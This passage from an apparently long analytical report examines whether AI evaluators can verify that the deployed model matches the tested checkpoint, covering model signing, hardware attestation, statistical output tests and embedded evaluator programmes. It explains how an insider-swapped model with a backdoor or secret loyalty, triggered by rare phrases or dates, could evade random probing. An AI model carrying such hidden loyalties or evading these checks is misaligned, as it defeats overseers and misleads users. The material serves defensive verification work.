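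A difference between the evaluated and served models is therefore normal, and evaluators can make it harmless by stating it clearly. It is worrying when they don't know about it, or when it makes the served model more dangerous than their report suggests.

### Where the analogy with XZ breaks down

The XZ archives remained available after the attack, so Malka could run his test months later. If a developer withdrew a closed model, outsiders would have only the answers that users had saved. They couldn't query the old version again or examine its internals. The developer might have kept the weights and a record of what each server was running, but outsiders would need its cooperation to investigate.

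Reviewers can also read source code for intent, which they can't do with weights. Anyone who noticed that XZ's altered macro file fed text to a shell could ask why. Two checkpoints of a large model can differ in billions of numbers, none of which means anything on its own. Trend Micro calls backdoors in weights nearly impossible to spot. Semgrep points out that users of a hosted model can look through its logged prompts and responses but can't see whether somebody has changed its weights through further training.

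A mismatch between model checkpoints is harder to interpret than one between software builds. Malka's two copies of liblzma should have been identical, so any difference needed an explanation. Another week of ordinary training would change almost all of a checkpoint's weights, and the developer would have an honest explanation for the mismatch. Someone could therefore hide a change among the legitimate ones.

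The analogy works better for the parts of a served model that are text or code. An engineer can read a system prompt, the rules for routing requests or the settings of a filter, and compare each with the version used in an evaluation. xAI could name the lines that caused Grok's behaviour in July 2025, which it could hardly have done if the cause had been a round of training. Even if developers showed auditors only these parts, auditors could catch some of the changes that are easiest to make.

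Even if the served model is identical to the one evaluated, it may behave differently in use than it did in testing. Help Net Security reports that AISI's main caveat about its test of GPT-6 Astra was that the model may have behaved differently after noticing signs of a simulation. The XZ backdoor also stayed inactive under some kinds of inspection, but investigators could still find its code in the library, whereas evaluators of a model mostly have to rely on its behaviour.

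### Could an insider swap the model?

The strongest case for worrying about insiders comes from work on the political uses of AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, because AI systems could do work that coups have always needed many willing people to do. One of their main concerns is secret loyalties, where a model appears to serve its users and obey the law but covertly advances the interests of one person or group. If such models later did much of the work of building their successors, they could pass the loyalty on.

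Someone could put such a model into service by swapping it in after evaluation. The evaluators would have tested a clean checkpoint, and people would rely on their report to trust a model the evaluators had never seen. Mada's experiment suggests that a simple backdoor needn't be technically difficult to add, since one small add-on per model was enough. A loyalty that guided a model sensibly through unfamiliar situations would be much harder to create than a backdoor with a fixed trigger, and his experiment provides no evidence that anyone can do it.

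An employee of an AI company would arguably find it harder to tamper with a model secretly than Jia Tan did to backdoor XZ. Jia Tan "self-merged" the backdoored version, in the words of *Beneath the Mask* (2025), and could also sign and publish the release archive. A company can require one engineer to approve the deployment of a model that another prepared. It can also record who changed what, and it can dismiss or sue an employee whose real name it knows.

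The scale of a commercial service also makes it harder to replace a model's weights everywhere. Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, through its own API and two outside cloud platforms, and tries to check each infrastructure change on all of them. Someone replacing the weights would have to get the new version through several technical processes and past the people who run them. A change limited to one platform or one customer would be easier, and would be enough for some purposes.

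OpenAI's controls on GPT-6 Astra include stricter isolation and encryption of its checkpoints, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Encryption makes a checkpoint harder to steal, but whether it also stops an employee from replacing one depends on who holds the keys and whether the servers reject unapproved weights. Outsiders rarely get these details, which would settle much of the argument.

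In May 2025, somebody circumvented xAI's review process, so having a rule is not enough. But that person changed a prompt, which is far easier than replacing a model's weights, and users noticed almost at once. Anthropic's case is more troubling for anyone who relies on tests after deployment, because its staff took weeks to understand three problems that nobody was trying to hide. Someone who swapped in a model with a secret loyalty would want it to give normal answers to almost everyone. Complaints and routine quality tests would be unlikely to expose such a model, so controls would have to prevent the swap.

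Requiring a second engineer's approval helps against a lone employee but much less against the head of the company, who could give orders to both engineers or choose people who won't object. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about leaders at least as much as about junior staff. Leaders could also have loyalty to themselves trained into the model before outsiders test it. The evaluated and served models would be identical, so comparing them would not reveal the loyalty.

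## Checking that the served model is the evaluated one

Comparing the evaluated model with the served one could expose a swap made after the evaluation. How much the comparison proves depends on what the person making it has access to. A few people can open the model's files, some may be able to get signed evidence from the servers, and everyone else can only compare the model's answers.

### Comparing the files

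Someone who has both sets of weights can compare their hashes. With a common hash function such as SHA-256, even a 140 GB model has a hash of only 64 characters. If the hashes match, the files are identical for all practical purposes.

A model usually consists of many files. OpenSSF, an industry foundation for the security of open-source software, has published a format for signing them together, called OpenSSF Model Signing:

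1. A program computes a hash of every file, including the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. The program writes the hashes into a list called a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest, so one signature covers everything on it.
4. Anyone who has the files can compute the hashes again and check them against the signed list.

Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of the signing tool. To verify a model, a user specifies the signer's expected identity and the login service that confirms it. IBM signs models in its Granite family under a company email address and publishes the commands for checking them. Before running them, users need to make sure their copy has no added, missing or modified files.

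Signing matters more for weights than for most software because a model is, as Google (2025) put it, "an uninspectable collection of weights". OpenSSF adds that the team that trains a model is generally not the one that deploys it, so the files are transferred at least once, within or between companies.

A valid signature doesn't prove that an evaluator ever saw the files, and the signer may be the attacker, as with XZ 5.6.0. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes hashing a model when it is ready for deployment, by which time the weights may differ from those the evaluators tested.

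Evaluators could close this gap by putting the hash of the tested checkpoint in their report. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the weights. However, evaluators who test a model over the internet never hold its files and would have to take the hash on trust. So someone independent would have to compute it on the developer's premises, from the same copy that answers the evaluators' questions.

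A legitimate conversion can also make the comparison fail. If the developer quantises the evaluated checkpoint, for example, every weight file gets a new hash. An auditor could repeat the conversion from the evaluated checkpoint and compare the result with the served files, but this works only if the conversion gives identical output each time. Malka's comparison of XZ libraries depended on the same condition. Further training is harder to repeat exactly, so the sensible response is to test the new checkpoint.

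The list of files also has to be complete, because the hash of the main weights would still match if somebody had attached a LoRA adapter or changed the system prompt or the routing rules. Even a complete list only describes files in storage, so it can't show which files a server has loaded into memory or which model wrote a particular answer.

Sharif makes this last point in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards. According to the draft, no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a specific model version and its training data, and Sharif proposes a scheme that would. Anyone can submit such a draft, and it has no official standing, but the gap it describes between signed files and unsigned answers does exist.

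### Signed statements from the servers

Hardware attestation can provide evidence of what a server is actually running. The details vary between manufacturers, but the usual sequence is this:

1. The manufacturer builds a private key into each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. As the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
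3. A checker sends the server a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the measurements together with that number, so nobody can reuse a statement from last week.
5. The checker verifies the signature and compares the measurements with the ones it expected.

For an AI model, the measured software must also hash the weights as it loads them and include the hash in the statement. Otherwise the checker learns that the server runs the right program, but not which model the program is using. If the evaluators have published the hash of their checkpoint, a matching hash in the statement shows that the server loaded the checkpoint they evaluated. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) studies services that covertly run a different model from the one they advertise, and evaluates this kind of protected hardware as a remedy.

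The checker also needs to know which measurements to accept. Apple already addresses this in Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It records the measurements of its approved server software in a public log that it can add to but can't edit without detection. It also publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it. A user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running software from the log can read it.

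Apple designed this system to protect users' privacy, but an AI developer could use the same arrangement to match the checkpoints it serves with its safety reports. An employee who wanted to serve a different model would have to add its measurement to the log, where others could see it. Similarly, if distributions had accepted only archives that they could recreate from XZ's public repository, Jia Tan would have had to put the altered build script there.

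Several parties still have to be honest and competent. The chip's manufacturer could issue a false key or make a design mistake. The measured software could contain a flaw that lets an operator change the model after the measurement. Physical access is a particular problem because the company being examined often owns the servers or can get to them. In 2025, researchers extracted attestation keys from server processors by tapping the connection to the memory chips. Anyone with such a key can sign false statements.

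It also matters who runs the check. Apple makes the devices that verify its servers, and an AI developer usually writes the app people use to talk to its model. An app that skipped the check, or accepted the wrong measurement, would look the same to its user as one that checked correctly. A business that connects through the API could write its own checking program, and outside researchers could do the same for everyone else.

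### Comparing answers

Outsiders can compare two models' answers without anyone's cooperation, but they need to compare many answers statistically. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same model can give different answers to the same question.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample test. The auditor collects one set of answers from a trusted copy of the model and another from the service, using the same questions and settings, and asks whether both sets could have come from one source. The test first needs a measure of how similar two answers are. A simple one, which *DiFR* (2025) describes, goes through both texts position by position and counts where the characters or tokens agree. The auditor then calculates:

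difference = similarity within set 1 + similarity within set 2 − 2 × similarity between the sets

Suppose two answers from the trusted copy agree on average in 60% of positions, two answers from the service in 58%, and one answer from each in 50%. The difference is 0.60 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and the difference would be close to zero. The auditor can see how far from zero it might be by chance by shuffling the answers between the two sets many times and repeating the calculation after each shuffle.

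Another test needs only one answer per question from the service. In this test, by Zhu and colleagues, which *DiFR* also explains, the auditor typically generates 100 answers to the same question with a trusted copy of the model, then uses that copy's probabilities to rank the service's answer among them. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to have any rank. If the service's answers keep ranking near the bottom, something is different. The auditor needs access to the trusted copy's probabilities, which in practice means having its weights.

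Honest providers run the same model on different chips, at different precisions and with different software, so its answers vary, and a test that is too sensitive would wrongly flag many of these providers. *API-TAIL* (2026) first adjusts for the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, which accounts for much of this variation. It then counts the answers that still look unusual and flags a provider only if there are more of them than a range of legitimate setups would produce.

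The test kept false alarms within its limit on all 26 ordinary honest services in the study. It could also detect a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model, using a few hundred requests that cost only cents, so cost is little reason not to run it. The services ran models from only two families, so the result may not apply to every model.

Other researchers have studied resellers, which offer access to well-known commercial models, often unofficially. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audits whether such services provide the models they claim. *KBF* (2026) tests them with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. The auditor asks the official service candidate questions and keeps those that get a stable answer, preferring ones that a cheaper model answers differently. Across 16 services, the method caught all 155 substitutions that would have been profitable for a reseller.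 It also raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself, but with so few comparisons, a method that wrongly accused 17% of honest services would still have about a one in twenty chance of raising none.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) extends this work to mixed routing, where a reseller sends only part of its traffic to a substitute model. It tests 16 models from 10 families and tries to estimate the share of requests sent to the substitute.

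These results are good, but most of them concern a different problem from the one in evaluation reports. Resellers who cheat want to save money, so they substitute a cheaper and usually quite different model. An insider who swapped checkpoints would more likely use the evaluated model with some extra training, which would respond to almost everything in nearly the same way. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that another tool, LLMmap, can tell 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy from eight questions. But LLMmap chooses from a set of known versions, which would not include a secretly altered checkpoint.

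*Referential Security* also discusses services that change while the provider honestly regards the model as the same one. Tests for substitution pool many answers to average out variation within a model. Pooling helps distinguish one model from another, but it is poor at detecting small changes in a single model.

The check also needs a reference to compare the service with. A reseller's service can be compared with the official one, and a model with public weights can be compared with a copy that anyone can run. For a closed model, the only proper reference is the evaluated checkpoint, which the developer keeps. Evaluators could get around this by saving a large set of answers while they had access, then putting the same questions to the public service after its release. They would need to use the same system prompt and settings both times, because an innocent difference in those could look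 like a different model.

A provider may also try to defeat the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers providers that substitute models at random, hide information or treat benchmark questions differently from ordinary ones. According to *Referential Security*, it concludes that software-only checks are unreliable against subtle substitutions. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about tests based only on output, and notes that many alternatives require either privileged access or a provider that truthfully reports which model it is running.

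### One request in 10,000

The statistical tests work best when the substitute often behaves differently from the evaluated model. If a provider sends 10% of requests to another model, an auditor who makes 44 requests has a 99% chance of reaching it at least once. A few hundred requests would reach it dozens of times, often enough for its unusual answers to stand out.

Now suppose that somebody has replaced the whole model with one that behaves differently on only 1 request in 10,000. Each random probe has a 0.9999 chance of missing the difference. The chance that 1,000 probes all miss it is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times:

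0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905

The auditor would see nothing unusual about 90% of the time. Larger tests do better, but slowly:

| Random probes | Chance that at least one meets the altered behaviour |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

Even these figures overstate how well the tests work. One odd answer among 30,000 would hardly change an average, and language models sometimes give odd answers anyway, so an auditor would probably attribute it to chance unless its content was alarming.

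The calculation also assumes that the probes resemble the requests that trigger the altered behaviour. If a backdoor responds only to a secret phrase, or only to one organisation's documents, a random question might have practically no chance of triggering it, and sending a million questions instead of a thousand would not help. A backdoor that activates on a certain date would pass every test before then. Random logins would never have triggered the XZ backdoor's commands either, because those required a private key.

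Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor because it slowed down every login. Altering a model's weights needn't slow it down, because the model does the same number of calculations with different numbers, so auditors can't count on noticing a change that way.

### Recomputing answers

Someone who has the evaluated weights can check an individual answer by recomputing it. Computers base their random choices on a seed, and the same seed always gives the same choices. If the provider discloses the seed, the full input and the settings, the checker can run the evaluated model on the same request and should get the same answer, token for token.

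*DiFR* contrasts this approach with the statistical tests, which check only whether the answers are typical of the model. A shared seed lets a verifier check whether the model would have given a particular answer.

Even an honest rerun may not match the served answer exactly, as the title of *DiFR* suggests. Small rounding differences between chips can change which token is chosen when two have almost the same probability, much as mixed precision did in Anthropic's servers in 2025. A checker therefore has to allow for near-ties, but rounding is a poor explanation for a served token to which the evaluated model gave almost no probability. Every token is a chance to notice such a mismatch, so a single altered answer of several hundred tokens could be enough to start an investigation.

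Recomputation is also the best response to the 1-in-10,000 problem. If a service handles a million requests a day and recomputes a random 1% of them, the chance that those 10,000 requests include at least one with altered behaviour is 63%. After three days it is about 95%. An equal number of random probes would give the same odds, but recomputation samples real traffic, so the sample can include a request where an attacker uses a secret phrase that a tester would never have thought to send. Recomputation would still miss a backdoor that its owner has not yet used.

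The method depends on an accurate log of the traffic. Someone who controls the servers could leave the affected requests out of the log, so nobody would recompute them. Signed answers, as Sharif proposes, would help because users could keep copies and ask an auditor to check them.

The other obstacle is privacy, because auditors would have to process what real people wrote, and AI companies have good reasons not to allow that. A developer could instead run the checks automatically on its own machines and show outsiders only the number of mismatches. The outsiders would then need to verify that the developer ran the right checking program, which again requires hashes and attestation, but for a much smaller piece of software.

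### What developers have said about versions

Evaluators have known for years that the model they test may not be the one released. The Alignment Research Center, from which the evaluation group METR later emerged, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its 2023 launch. It said that a reliable judgment would require experiments on the final version, and it also asked for evaluators to do their own fine-tuning. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the statement.

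OpenAI has since given some outside assessors both early checkpoints of its model o3 and the final launch candidates, according to its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025). This is an improvement because a launch candidate has less time to change before release. But "launch candidate" names a stage in development, not a particular set of weights, so readers of a report can't use the term to check whether the model they are talking to, perhaps months later, is still the one that assessors tested.

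NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that several leading AI companies signed a White House accord in September 2026, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess their safety practices. An auditor could decide to check which model version is in service, but a company could fulfil the pledge without that check.

Anthropic and OpenAI made the strongest promises in the same month. Both said they would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could compare the hash in an evaluation record with the hash of the files on the servers, if the company let them see its deployment records, which show what software and weights it has put into service and when.

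### What the embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces employee-like access, beginning in October, for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

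Whether METR can check the served version therefore depends largely on whether Anthropic's risk teams can see deployment records, and they may well be able to. Before the October announcement, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that evaluators would be able to examine how models are "built and deployed". That could include the records but doesn't guarantee access to them. The limits on access would not prevent a comparison of hashes, which requires neither customer data nor knowledge of the architecture, but they would prevent METR from recomputing answers to real customers.

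OpenAI's terms are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four outside organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the list of what they may receive. The list includes checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, but not deployment records. OpenAI also said that the first assessments would focus on models "during training and internal use", before public release.

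The tasks that the two companies and their evaluators have announced fit that description:

| Evaluator | Company | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assess risks and publish the results |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and test the systems that monitor for it |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing or internal use |
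| Goodfire | OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Review the company's alignment tests after training |

None of OpenAI's four evaluators is responsible for checking that the public receives the model they examined. Transluce may come closest. Its first project lasts only six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. But Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. That study could easily cover which checkpoint OpenAI then released.

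Critics think OpenAI has fallen short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time. By OpenAI's account, METR's assessment will cover less than METR had proposed (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

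Mowshowitz also thinks the programme does not meet Altman's commitment, but he is glad it exists and thinks the four organisations are good choices. For identifying versions, the missing Slack access matters less than the missing deployment records, because engineers' messages might show that something was wrong, but a record of hashes would show whether the weights had changed.

Much of the argument about these programmes has been over publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes negotiations in which both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Among the first results was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to give its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had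 found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up competitors' work.

Checking version identity should cause less trouble. An evaluator could report whether the served weights matched the tested ones without telling a competitor anything about how to build a model. This would be among the easiest findings for a company to allow an evaluator to report, so it would be reasonable to ask for it in the next round of agreements.

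At present, an evaluator at OpenAI could learn of a mismatch and be unable to report it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the evaluators' access as "scoped", and OpenAI's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, restrict what Apollo can publish from conversations with staff. If an engineer mentioned that the public model was not the one Apollo had tested, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how that limited its conclusions. With access to the deployment records, Apollo could establish this itself.
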